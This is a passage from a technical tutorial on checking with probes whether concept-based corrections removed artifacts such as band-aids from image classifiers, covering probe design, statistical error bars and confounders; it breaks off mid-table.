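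She should compare the two models at the same layer, not one layer with another. VGG-16 has 64 channels in its first convolutional layers and 512 in its last, so a linear probe has eight times as many weights there. Part of any rise in a curve across layers may come from those extra weights.

The output layer is linear, so if artifact and clean images have the same average activation in the layer before it, they also have the same average score for every class, though individual predictions may still change. A high probe AUC in that layer means less, because the output layer may ignore the direction that the probe uses.

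There is no rule for which layer to correct, either. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because it most likely holds disentangled representations, but they leave the choice of the best layer as an open question. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues corrected VGG-16 after the 11th of 13 convolutional layers for planted artifacts and after the 12th for band-aids. When they repeated the correction at each convolutional layer, pattern-CAVs outperformed filter-CAVs on artifact images at the layers closer to the output.

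### What each kind of probe measures

A linear probe measures whether one direction in the activations separates artifact images from clean ones. CAV-based corrections are meant to remove this linear separability, and it is the right property to test for anything that uses the layer linearly, including a linear head.

A nearest-neighbour probe gives each image the label of the most similar labelled images. It works well only if the artifact makes images similar overall, which a linear probe does not require. Suppose a layer has 512 neurons with independent noise of variance 1, and the artifact shifts activations by 3 along one direction. The best linear probe classifies 93% of images correctly. The squared distance between two clean images averages 1,024 with a standard deviation of 64, and adding the artifact to one of them raises the average by only 9. Nearest neighbours therefore do only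 somewhat better than guessing, so a low score from this probe is poor evidence that an artifact has gone.

Small neural networks and concept activation regions can both detect curved boundaries. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, by Pahde and colleagues, mentions concept activation regions as a non-linear alternative to CAVs that uses a radial kernel. Linear and non-linear probes can give very different results, as they did on the face images of He and colleagues after LEACE.

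A probe can also have too much capacity. A large enough network could learn to detect band-aids from raw pixels, without the classifier. Trained on activations, it can likewise build a band-aid detector from whatever edges and colours the layer preserves, and its score then reflects the probe more than the layer. A sensible limit is the capacity of the classifier's head. For a correction at the last convolutional layer, a small network is a fair approximation of VGG-16's fully connected head, but ResNet-18's head is linear and can't use information that only a neural network can find.

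Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe learns by itself. Their probes labelled words, for example by part of speech. The control task gives each distinct word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurs. Because the labels are random, the representations cannot encode them, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences has memorised them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the representation if its selectivity is low.

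Giving each photograph a random label leaves every probe at chance on new photographs, because photographs don't recur the way words do. If the dataset has several photographs of the same lesion, the developer can instead give each lesion a random label, fit the probe on some of each lesion's photographs and score it on the others. She should do this for both models, since a correction can change how easily a probe recognises individual lesions.

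Random labels do not reveal when a probe builds an artifact detector out of general-purpose features. That requires a comparison with networks that never trained on the task. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) gives an example from text. It uses a linear probe on the language model BERT to detect whether all the words of one sentence also occur in another, a cue that models use as a shortcut when they judge whether the second sentence implies the first. On a balanced set, the probe scored 59.7% on a BERT with random weights, 77.4% on the pretrained BERT and 88.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. About 70% of the fine-tuned model's margin over chance was therefore present before fine-tuning. An image classifier pretrained on ImageNet may well encode band-aids before fine-tuning too, in which case there is no reason to expect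 a correction to push the score below the pretrained level.

### Saturated scores

A re-probe can miss a large change if the probe on the original model scores 1.000. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a clear example in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. They gave the model 250 text puzzles about following directions and 250 about evaluating Boolean expressions, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. A logistic probe on all 4,096 dimensions had a cross-validated accuracy of 1.000 at every one of the 32 layers. They attribute this to vocabulary, since the direction puzzles are full of words like "left" and "forward" and the Boolean puzzles are full of words like "True" and "and".

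A second probe used only the projection of the activations onto a fixed axis between the average embeddings of text tokens and image tokens. This much weaker probe did show differences between layers, with a mean accuracy of 0.944 in layers 0 to 6, 0.982 in layers 7 to 15 and 0.683 in layers 16 to 31. But it never scored more than 1.45 standard deviations above probes on 22 random directions, so the differences have little to do with that particular axis. In a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, random directions identified the puzzle type with an average accuracy of 0.825 at layer 8, compared with only 0.540 for the axis under study. Anyone who uses a one-dimensional probe to avoid saturation should plot random directions beside it.

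Zhang and colleagues also tested a harder question that could not be answered from vocabulary. Using only the direction-following puzzles, they trained probes to predict whether the path ended ahead of its starting point or behind it. Accuracy across ten model configurations was between 0.825 and 0.904, compared with 0.67 for always giving the more common answer, so it had room to rise or fall. The best layer depended on the question, even for the same puzzles. In eight of the ten configurations, this probe did best at the embedding layer, before the first block, while a probe for the distance from the starting point did best at late layers.

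Some arithmetic shows how much a saturated score can hide. If the probe's outputs for the two groups are normally distributed with equal spread and their averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{accuracy}=\Phi(d/2),\qquad \text{AUC}=\Phi(d/\sqrt2),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. Suppose $d$ is 12 in the original model and the correction cuts it to 6. The AUC is 1.000 to three decimals both times. The accuracy falls from 100% to 99.87%, which amounts to a quarter of an error in 200 test images. The correction has removed half of the artifact's separation and the re-probe shows no change. Reporting $d$ itself, computed on held-out images, would show it.

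Planted artifacts are particularly prone to saturation because every copy is alike. Natural concepts are usually harder to classify, and Nicolson and colleagues put the typical accuracy of a CAV's classifier at 80 to 95%. The developer should check the original model's curve first. If it is flat at 1.000, she needs a weaker probe, a harder classification task or a finer score before she can learn anything from the corrected model's curve.

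### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020) proposed such a score, minimum description length, which takes into account how much data a probe needs as well as how well it ends up doing. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, and only the sender has the artifact labels. The score is the number of bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In the online version, they divide the $n$ labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1<t_2<\dots<t_S=n$. The sender transmits the first block without any help, at $\log_2 K$ bits per label for $K$ possible labels. Both sides then train a probe on the first block and use its predicted probabilities to encode the second, train a new probe on the first two blocks to encode the third, and so on:

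$$L_{\text{online}}=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\bigl(y_{t_i+1},\dots,y_{t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1},\dots,x_{t_{i+1}}\bigr),$$

where $p_{\theta_i}$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. Dividing the cost of transmitting every label without help by this number gives the compression,

$$\mathcal C=\frac{L_{\text{unif}}}{L_{\text{online}}},\qquad L_{\text{unif}}=n\log_2K .$$

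A compression of 1 means that the activations did not help, and higher values mean that the probe extracts the labels more easily.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 images and two possible labels, $L_{\text{unif}}$ is 1,000 bits. On the original model, the probe is almost perfect after 50 images. The first 50 labels take 50 bits to encode and the other 950 take 0.02 bits each, for a total of 69 bits and a compression of 14.5. On the corrected model, the probe needs 400 images to get that good. If the first 50 labels again take 50 bits, and the rest take 0.8 bits each up to image 100, 0.6 up to image 200, 0.3 up to image 400 and 0.02 after that, the total is 222 bits and the compression is 4.5. A probe trained on all 1,000 images would score close to 1.000 on both models.

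Mendelson and Belinkov report both compression and accuracy, always with a linear probe. Two variants of one debiasing method gave almost the same accuracy for the word-overlap cue, 92.6% and 93.0%, but compressions of 4.0 and 4.9, with spreads of 0.5 and 0.3 over training runs. Compression therefore separates the two models better than accuracy does, though not decisively. It depends on the number of examples, their order and the block boundaries, so it is only comparable between models if all three are the same.

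### Separating well and pointing the wrong way

As in the two-neuron example, a probe can separate the groups well while its weights point away from the artifact's direction. Dreyer and colleagues computed two alignments between a CAV $h$ and the change $\Delta a(x)$ that an inserted artifact causes in the activations:

$$\bar s=\cos\bigl(h,\ \operatorname{mean}_x\Delta a(x)\bigr),\qquad s=\operatorname{mean}_x\cos\bigl(h,\Delta a(x)\bigr).$$

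The overall alignment is the cosine already reported for VGG-16, above 0.9 for pattern-CAVs and below 0.6 for the others. ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 showed a similar trend. A second measure compares the CAV with the change in each image separately. It was lower for all CAV types, though often twice as high for pattern-CAVs as for the others. The artifact has little effect on some images, such as a dark photograph with a black timestamp.

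For the three planted artifacts, the heatmaps from every type of CAV highlighted the artifact about equally well, even when the CAV was poorly aligned. A developer therefore can't infer from a convincing heatmap that a CAV points in the right direction.

The gap also appears before the last layer. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues found that pattern-CAVs aligned better at every convolutional layer of VGG-16 on three datasets.

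Nor does it require an unusual network. By the Kantorovich inequality, the cosine between the best linear filter, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, and the artifact's shift $\delta$ can be as low as

$$\frac{2\sqrt{\kappa}}{1+\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest variance along any direction divided by the smallest. For $\kappa=9$ this is 0.6, and for $\kappa=100$ it is 0.2. Activations with hundreds of correlated neurons easily have such ratios.

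A good re-probe score thus doesn't justify reusing the probe's weights for a correction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, a VGG-16 trained on ISIC images with planted timestamps was 28% accurate when every test image had a timestamp. RR-ClArC raised this to 36% with an SVM's filter-CAV and to 69% with a pattern-CAV. For ResNet-18 on the hand radiographs, however, the pattern-CAV did worse than the SVM's on brightened images (67% accuracy against 73%), possibly because other useful signals correlate with the artifact's direction. On the skin lesions, the pattern-CAV raised ResNet-18's accuracy on timestamped images from 54% to 73% but reduced its accuracy on clean ones from 84% to 76%.

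The probe's weights are also a poor basis for measuring reliance. Pahde and colleagues built a version of FunnyBirds, a synthetic dataset of cartoon birds, in which exactly one body part defines each of ten classes. A model has to use that part, so its TCAV score should lie as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-CAVs gave such scores for all three architectures, but filter-CAVs did so only for ResNet-18 and understated the dependence of VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0.

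### Regularisation, scaling and whitening

Most probes penalize large weights, which makes the score depend on the scale of the activations. If fine-tuning shrinks a layer's activations to a tenth of their size, the probe needs weights ten times as large to give the same outputs. The same $\lambda$ then penalizes the probe ten times as much under the SVM penalty $\lambda\lVert h\rVert$, and a hundred times as much under a squared penalty. The AUC can therefore fall even though the layer holds the same information. Choosing $\lambda$ separately for each model, with the same wide grid and selection rule, avoids this problem. Dreyer and colleagues, for example, searched from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{5}$ for their regression CAVs.

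The penalty also favours some directions over others. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrite the penalised loss in terms of the principal directions of the activations, where $\lambda_j$ is now the variance along direction $j$ and $v_j$ is the probe's weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1. The penalty becomes

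$$\tau\sum_j\frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

For the same influence on the probe's output, the L2 penalty is 400 times as large along a direction with variance 0.01 as along one with variance 4. A correction that squeezes the artifact into a low-variance direction therefore lowers the score of an L2-regularised probe, even if the artifact stands out just as clearly from the noise there.

This bias can also lead the probe to learn a shortcut. Holstege and colleagues simulated 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant attribute agreed with the label 90% of the time and had five times the scale of the relevant feature. Logistic regression relied heavily on the attribute and did badly on test data without the correlation. In a re-probe, the band-aid is the relevant feature and the diagnosis is the irrelevant attribute correlated with it. If the difference between moles and other lesions dominates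 the layer's variance, a regularised probe may learn to detect moles and still score well at detecting band-aids. Using comparison images with the same diagnosis prevents this.

Whitening is a more general remedy. It centres the activations, removes correlations between neurons and gives every direction variance 1, so the penalty applies equally to all directions. In the simulation, it brought accuracy close to perfect as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. Standardising each neuron separately is weaker because it leaves the correlations in place.

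Whitening also removes the difference between filters and patterns, because it turns $\Sigma_a$ into the identity, and the least-squares filter $\Sigma_a^{-1}c$ then equals $c$. But $\Sigma_a$ is hard to estimate when the number of neurons is close to the number of images, as in a re-probe with 512 channels and about 500 images. Some estimated variances are then almost zero, and whitening inflates directions that contain only noise. Holstege and colleagues address this with a shrinkage estimator that adjusts each estimated variance.

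In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues tested centring, scaling each neuron by its maximum, and both together. Scaling improved the alignment of filter-CAVs, but pattern-CAVs remained better aligned under every setting, and their alignment did not change. The AUC of a pattern-CAV, however, does depend on scaling. Suppose the artifact shifts one neuron by 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and another, independent neuron by 1 with a standard deviation of 5. The pattern $(2,1)$ gives an AUC of 0.74, because the noisy second neuron contributes most of the variation. After standardisation the pattern is $(2,0.2)$ and the AUC is 0.92. An unregularised linear probe would have the same AUC with or without standardisation.

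### Pooling of spatial maps

At a convolutional layer, the developer has to choose whether and how to pool the activations before giving them to the probe. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues list three options: the full three-dimensional block, one number per channel after maximum or average pooling over positions, and one number per position after pooling over channels. Dreyer and colleagues use the maximum over positions.

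The better choice depends on the artifact. For example, a channel might have 14 × 14 = 196 positions, with independent noise of standard deviation 1 at each. A band-aid raises the channel's value by 4 at four positions, and a brightness change raises it by 0.5 everywhere. The table gives the approximate distance between images with and without each artifact, in standard deviations of the pooled value.

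| Artifact | Average pooling | Maximum pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Band-aid, +4 at 4 positions | 1.1 | 4 |
| Brightness, +0.5 at all positions | 7 | 1.2 |

In a real network, noise is correlated between neighbouring positions, which makes the contrast smaller but doesn't change the direction of the effect. With the wrong pooling, an artifact that the network represents clearly can look half erased in both models.

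The full block avoids this loss but creates other problems. For VGG-16's last convolutional layer, it has 512 × 196 = 100,352 values per image, far more than the number of images in most audits. It also preserves location. Nicolson and colleagues show that a CAV can represent a concept at a particular place, such as stripes on the left of the image, if all the examples have it there. A developer who pastes every timestamp into the bottom right corner may get a probe that detects timestamps only in that corner. Whether that probe's score stays high or falls, it would then be weak evidence about timestamps elsewhere.

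### Settings to hold fixed

Some settings must be identical for the two models. For others, such as scaling factors and regularisation strength, the developer must use the same procedure to set the values separately for each model. If she reuses the original model's values on the corrected model, she weakens the new probe and makes the correction look better than it is.

| Choice | Keep identical | Estimate separately for each model |
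|---|---|---|
| Images | Artifact and comparison images, and their split | |
| Layer | The exact point of measurement, such as before or after the ReLU | |
| Pooling | Type, and the positions or channels it covers | |
| Scaling | The recipe, including any shrinkage | Means, variances and covariances, from the fitting images |
| Probe | Type, size, solver and random seeds | Weights |
| Regularisation | Grid of strengths and selection rule | The selected strength |
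| Score | AUC, or description length with the same order and blocks | |

Both networks must run in evaluation mode, because dropout and batch normalisation otherwise change the activations from one run to the next. Filter-based probes vary with the random seed when the groups overlap, especially with little data. The developer should therefore fit each probe with several seeds and compare the gap between the two models with the spread across seeds.

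## How many samples are needed, and which comparison images

Labelled artifact images are usually scarce. A developer who searches a skin-lesion dataset by hand may find 60 images with band-aids, while the layer she wants to re-probe has 512 channels. A probe with more weights than images can separate any two groups in the fitting set, so only its score on held-out images is informative. If she holds out half of the band-aid images, that score has a wide margin of error.

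### Perfect separation on the fitting images

In two classes, $p$ points can be labelled in $2^p$ ways. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of these labellings a hyperplane through the origin of an $N$-dimensional space can separate without error. Call this number $C(p,N)$. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Add one point to the existing $p$. Every labelling that was separable before remains separable with the new point on at least one side. If a separating hyperplane passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put the point on either side, so that labelling counts twice. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(p,N-1)$ such labellings. Therefore

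$$C(p+1,N)=C(p,N)+C(p,N-1),\qquad C(p,N)=2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The formula assumes that no set of $N$ or fewer points is linearly dependent. If $p\le N$, the sum runs over all the binomial coefficients, so $C(p,N)=2^p$ and a hyperplane can separate every labelling. With 100 images and 512 channels, a linear probe can therefore reach 100% accuracy on the fitting images, whether the labels mark band-aids or odd file numbers. Even with 1,000 images, it can perfectly separate more than three quarters of all possible labellings.

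Cover also asked when the fitting images determine the label of a new one. He called a new point ambiguous if one error-free hyperplane puts it in the first class and another puts it in the second. With 100 images in 512 dimensions, every new image is ambiguous. The regularisation and the solver then determine which error-free probe the developer gets.

Too few fitting images also lower the held-out score. Suppose a layer has $m=512$ neurons with independent noise of variance 1, and the artifact shifts the average activation by a distance $\delta$. A probe that uses the difference between the two group averages, estimated from $n$ images per group, picks up a random error of variance $2/n$ in every neuron. Along the estimated direction, the groups are about

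$$d=\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2+2m/n}}$$

standard deviations apart. The table gives the resulting AUC.

| Shift $\delta$ | 30 fitting images per group | 300 per group | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (original model) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 (corrected model) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

When the probe is fitted on 30 images per group, a correction that halves the shift scores almost as low as one that erases it, although a well-estimated probe would still reach 0.86 on the halved shift. A low re-probe score from a small fitting set is therefore weak evidence that the artifact is gone.

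### The error bar on a held-out score

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a standard error for the AUC. For $n_a$ artifact images and $n_c$ clean images in the scoring set, and an AUC of $A$, it is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_a-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_c-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_a\,n_c}} .$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random artifact images both score higher than one random clean image, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random artifact image scores higher than two random clean ones. The usual shortcut is to set $Q_1=A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2=2A^2/(1+A)$, which is exact if the scores follow exponential distributions. At $A=0.80$ these are 0.667 and 0.711. With 30 images on each side,

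$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.16+29\times0.0267+29\times0.0711}{900}}\approx0.058 .$$

| AUC | 30 per side | 100 per side | 300 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.075 | 0.041 | 0.024 |
| 0.70 | 0.068 | 0.037 | 0.021 |
| 0.80 | 0.058 | 0.031 | 0.018 |
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.009 |

Suppose the original model scores 0.80 and the corrected one 0.70, each on its own 30 images per side. The standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.058^2+0.068^2}\approx0.089$, so the drop is only 1.1 standard errors and may well be noise. With 300 images per side, it would be 3.6 standard errors. The standard error is largest at chance (0.50), the score a developer hopes to see after correction. With 30 images per side, a score of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.35 to 0.65, so considerable separability could remain.

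Extra clean images help only a little, because the number of artifact images limits how far the standard error can fall. With 30 artifact images and 300 clean ones, the standard error at 0.80 falls from 0.058 to 0.050, and no number of clean images can bring it below 0.049.

The formula is reliable enough for planning. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* compares it with DeLong's method, which uses the full set of scores, on 40 drug-docking problems and finds close agreement. The two largest disagreements were on problems with only eight and sixteen positive cases. The formula fails when the AUC is exactly 1.000, because it gives an error of zero. Resampling the images also gives an error of zero, since every resample is perfectly separated.

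### Comparing two models on the same images

Both models should be scored on the same images for statistical reasons too. Some images are hard for both probes, for example a photograph with a pale, half-visible band-aid, and their effect partly cancels in the difference. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) takes this correlation into account. If the two AUCs have a correlation of $r$, the standard error of their difference is

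$$\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2+\mathrm{SE}_2^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_1\mathrm{SE}_2}.$$

For a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 with 30 images per side, the standard error of the difference is 0.089 at $r=0$, 0.063 at $r=0.5$ and 0.041 at $r=0.8$. The fall is therefore 1.1, 1.6 or 2.5 standard errors, depending on how similarly the two probes rank the images. Pairing helps least when the correction works best, because the probe scores of a model that no longer encodes band-aids are close to random and correlate little with the original ones.

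*Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* (Emir, Can and colleagues, 2026) gives the sample sizes needed to compare two medical tests on the same patients when the first test has an AUC of 0.80. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference, a study needs 36 to 142 people per group if the second test's AUC is 0.90, and 909 to 3,709 if it is 0.82. For continuous scores, like those of a probe, raising the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 cut the number needed by 68%. Detecting a fall from 0.80 to 0.70 takes somewhat more images than detecting a rise to 0.90, because the standard error is larger at lower AUCs.

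The developer does not have to estimate $r$ if she resamples the scored images:

1. Fit one probe per model on the fitting images, and score every held-out image with both.
2. Draw as many artifact images as the held-out set contains, with replacement, and do the same for the clean images.
3. Compute both AUCs on this one draw and record the difference.
4. Repeat 2,000 times. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences is a 95% interval.

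If the artifact images are altered copies of the clean ones, each draw should take an image and its copy together. If the dataset has several photographs of the same lesion, each draw should take whole lesions, because treating near-duplicates as independent samples makes the interval too narrow.

The interval is computed with the two probes held fixed, so it leaves out the variation from the choice of fitting images. The developer can see this variation by repeating the whole procedure on several random splits. With only 60 artifact images, five-fold cross-validation is a sensible choice because it uses every image for scoring once. She should compute the AUC separately within each fold, since scores from different probes are not on the same scale.

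### How much the fitted direction varies

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measured how much a CAV changes when only the comparison images change. They drew $N$ random comparison images from a pool of 1,000, with $N$ between 10 and 300, and fitted 50 CAVs for each $N$. The concepts were stripes, zigzags and dots in ResNet-50, a common image classifier. They measured variability as the sum of the variances of the CAV's components over the 50 fits.

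They prove that for logistic regression this variability falls in proportion to $1/N$ as $N$ grows, and derive similar results for SVMs and for the difference between group averages, which gives the direction of the pattern-CAV. In the experiments, they fitted a curve of the form $a/N+b$. The table shows the fitted curves for one layer of ResNet-50 and the values calculated from them.

| Method | Fitted curve | 30 reference images | 300 reference images |
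|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | $7.71/N+0.0999$ | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | $3.01/N+0.488$ | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Difference of averages | $7.24/N+0.0106$ | 0.25 | 0.03 |

Using ten times as many reference images reduced the variability of the difference-of-averages CAV about sevenfold, but hardly changed that of the hinge-loss CAV, the kind closest to an SVM's. The theory has no constant term $b$, so the small change for the hinge-loss CAV probably reflects the solver or the limited range of $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend the difference of averages with as many reference images as possible when a stable direction matters, as it does for a correction.

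They also varied the number of concept images, using the same protocol for the reference images. More concept images generally made the CAV more stable for images, tables, text and a vision-language model. For a developer with 30 band-aid images, the number of concept images is the tighter constraint. If both groups have equal variance, going from 30 to 300 clean images reduces the variance of the difference between the group averages by 45%, and an unlimited supply would reduce it by only 50%.

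TCAV scores, which some correction papers use to measure reliance, often remained unstable even after the CAV stabilized. The score counts only the sign of each image's sensitivity, so a tiny change in the CAV can flip the sign for an image whose sensitivity is close to zero. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a user may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging scores over several independent sets of reference images reduces the variance in proportion to the number of sets. Before crediting a correction with a fall in the TCAV score, the developer should therefore check how much the score varies between sets on the original model.

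Their study measures the direction of the CAV and not its AUC, which can be steadier.

### When the probe learns the class

Since band-aids in ISIC 2019 appear only beside moles, a probe fitted against clean images of all lesions can score well by recognising moles. Suppose half of the clean images show moles, and a probe detects moles perfectly but contains no information about band-aids. Every artifact image then scores higher than the clean non-moles and the same as the clean moles, so the AUC is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. In general, if a share $q$ of the clean images belongs to the artifact's class, a probe that detects only that class has an AUC of $1-q/2$.

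In this example, an ideal correction would leave the score at about 0.75 and look like a failure, while one that damages the diagnosis would lower the score and look like a success.

*Reactive Model Correction* reports that artifact directions can closely follow the class and partly represent features other than the artifact. Its networks were trained on synthetic images of two bird species, in which a green box always went with one label. In ResNet-18, images of that species without the box also had high values along the pattern-CAV for the box. On ISIC, photographs without reflections but with pale skin or white patches had high values along the CAV for light reflections.

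One remedy is to compare images of moles with band-aids only to images of moles without them. The result then applies only to moles, so the developer does not learn whether the network also encodes a band-aid beside a melanoma.

If an artifact occurs in several classes, as rulers do, a researcher can match the class proportions in the comparison set. For 40 melanomas and 20 moles with rulers, she would choose images without rulers in the same two-to-one ratio. Knowing an image's class then doesn't help predict whether it contains a ruler. Computing the AUC within each class and averaging the results is a further safeguard, because it never compares images from different classes.

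The third remedy is to paste the artifact onto copies of the clean images. Each pair shares the same lesion, skin and diagnosis, so only the artifact and the traces of pasting can separate the two groups. *Reactive Model Correction* did this for ISIC by cropping artifacts out of real photographs and overlaying them on 1,000 clean images from the associated classes. It computed pattern-CAVs from these pairs and from the dataset's own artifact and clean images, then compared the two kinds by their average cosine similarity with the change in activations that a pasted artifact causes.

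| Band-aid pattern-CAV | Pasted pairs | Dataset images |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.45 | −0.08 |

The comparison favours the pasted pairs because alignment is measured against the effect of pasting. Even so, a cosine of −0.08 means that the direction from the dataset images was almost unrelated to the band-aid. Pasted pairs did not consistently improve filter-CAVs. For the reflection artifact in VGG-16, the filter-CAV from pasted pairs was less well aligned than the one from dataset images (0.18 against 0.43).

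Pasting only partly solves the shortage of artifact images. If the developer pastes 60 band-aids onto 1,000 photographs, she has 1,000 artifact images but only 60 distinct band-aids. A random split of the images puts the same band-aids in both parts, so the probe can score well by recognising individual band-aids. She should divide the band-aids between fitting and scoring, and resample band-aids rather than images when she computes the interval. She should also score the probe on whatever real artifact images she has, because the edges of a pasted patch may be easier to detect than a band-aid.

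### Correlated concepts

The class is not the only possible confounder. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, studied CAVs for the 40 labelled attributes of CelebA, such as "beard" and "necktie". Attributes that often occur together had CAVs with similar directions, because each CAV was fitted without regard to the others. Their method fits all the CAVs together and adds a penalty on their overlap,

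$$\lVert CC^\top-I\rVert_F^2,$$

where each row of $C$ is one CAV, so that $CC^\top$ contains their pairwise cosine similarities. They measured two things on VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Orthogonality is one minus the average absolute cosine between a CAV and the others, and the AUC shows whether the CAV still separates its concept.

Starting from ordinary pattern-CAVs, the method made the CAVs almost perfectly orthogonal within 300 epochs, while their average AUC dropped only slightly. The change varied by concept, and in VGG-16 the AUC rose most for "pale skin" and fell most for "young". If the orthogonality penalty was too strong, the average AUC dropped sharply, because the CAVs became orthogonal without representing their concepts.

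They then tested the CAVs by using them to correct a network. They added a timestamp to 40% of the CelebA images of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and trained VGG-16 to recognise blond hair. They also added a white box to half of the images with a timestamp and 10% of those without. P-ClArC with the ordinary pattern-CAV for the timestamp slightly improved accuracy on images with timestamps but markedly reduced it on clean ones. With the orthogonalised CAV, accuracy was good on both kinds of image.

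The re-probe can also be misleading in this setup. A probe that detects only the white box separates timestamp images from the rest with an AUC of $(1+0.5-0.1)/2=0.70$. Orthogonalising the CAVs does not prevent this, because a newly fitted probe uses any cue that separates the two groups. The orthogonalised CAV may even get a worse re-probe score than the ordinary pattern-CAV, although it gives the better correction. The ordinary pattern-CAV removes the whole average difference between images with and without timestamps, including the part due to boxes, which guarantees a score of 0.5 on the fitting data. The orthogonalised CAV can leave the box part in place, and the re-probe will detect it. The remedy is again to use comparison images that have boxes as often as the timestamp images do.

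### Baselines and what to report

The spread of scores from a shuffled-label baseline shows how far the held-out AUC can differ from 0.5 by chance. The developer randomly reassigns the artifact labels, repeats every step including the choice of regularisation strength, and computes the held-out AUC, perhaps 200 times. If she matched the classes, she should shuffle within each class. The probe will often still separate the fitting images perfectly, as Cover's count predicts, but the held-out scores should centre on 0.5.

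If the baseline's centre is above 0.5, the procedure leaks information. One common leak is choosing the best layer by its held-out score. With 30 images per side and 13 layers whose errors were independent, the best of the 13 scores would average about 0.62 even if no layer encoded the artifact. Another is having photographs of the same lesion in both parts of the split. This leak shows up in the baseline only if the developer shuffles labels by lesion, as in a control task.

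An untrained-network baseline uses the same architecture with random weights, like the random BERT in Mendelson and Belinkov's comparison. If the untrained network scores 0.90 and the correction lowers the trained network's score from 0.98 to 0.91, little of what training added is left to remove. The baseline needs several random initialisations, because a single one may happen to preserve the artifact unusually well or badly.

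A report on a re-probe should state at least the following:

- the number of artifact and clean images used for fitting and for scoring, by class, with the number of distinct lesions or patients and, for pasted artifacts, the number of distinct originals;
- how the developer split the images, which images she kept together, and whether any of them had played a part in the correction;
- the number of splits and probe seeds, and the spread of the AUC across them;
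- the AUC of both models at every layer she probed, with a 95% interval for each and a paired interval for the difference;
- the average and the 95th percentile of the shuffled-label scores, and the number of shuffles;
- the AUC of the untrained network at the same layers, with the number of initialisations.

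## Controlled experiments with known confounders

On real data, a developer rarely knows how strongly a model uses an artifact, so she may not know how even a carefully estimated re-probe score relates to reliance. Experimenters avoid this problem by choosing which training images carry the artifact. They can then test the model on images where the correlation between artifact and label is missing or reversed. A model that relies on the artifact does worse on those images.

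### A benchmark that measures both

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, measured reliance and separability in the same networks. They used three datasets:

- Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell 0–4 from 5–9, and the artifact is the thickness of the strokes.
- CheXpert, a set of chest radiographs. The task is to detect fluid around the lungs, and the artifact is the patient's sex.
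- OCT scans, which show cross-sections of the retina. The task is to detect deposits called drusen, and the artifact is a filter that removes a narrow band of spatial frequencies, as a faulty scanner might.

In each training set, the artifact matched the label in 95% of images. For example, nearly all low digits were thin and nearly all high digits were thick.

Each network compresses an image into four numbers and splits them into two pairs. One linear layer predicts the task label from the first pair, $z_1$, and another predicts the artifact from the second, $z_2$. Several of the methods add a penalty $D$ on the dependence between the pairs, so that training minimises

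$$\mathcal L_{\text{task and artifact}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2).$$

$D$ can be distance correlation, which compares the distances between images in $z_1$ with the distances between the same images in $z_2$ and is zero only if the pairs are independent. It can also be MINE, which trains a second neural network to estimate the mutual information between the pairs, or the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares their distributions. The benchmark also includes an adversary that tries to predict the artifact, and rebalancing, which repeats images with rare combinations of label and artifact until all combinations are equally common.

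To measure reliance, Müller and Berens computed the task AUC on a test set with the correlation reversed, so that 95% of the images had combinations of task label and artifact that were rare in training. To measure separability, they predicted the artifact from $z_1$ with a 30-nearest-neighbour probe. They used a test set in which the artifact was balanced across task labels, so the probe could not score well by recognising the class. The table gives both measures in percent, with AUCs averaged over five cross-validation folds. Chance accuracy for the probe is 50%.

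| Training method | Digits: AUC | Digits: probe | CheXpert: AUC | CheXpert: probe | OCT: AUC | OCT: probe |
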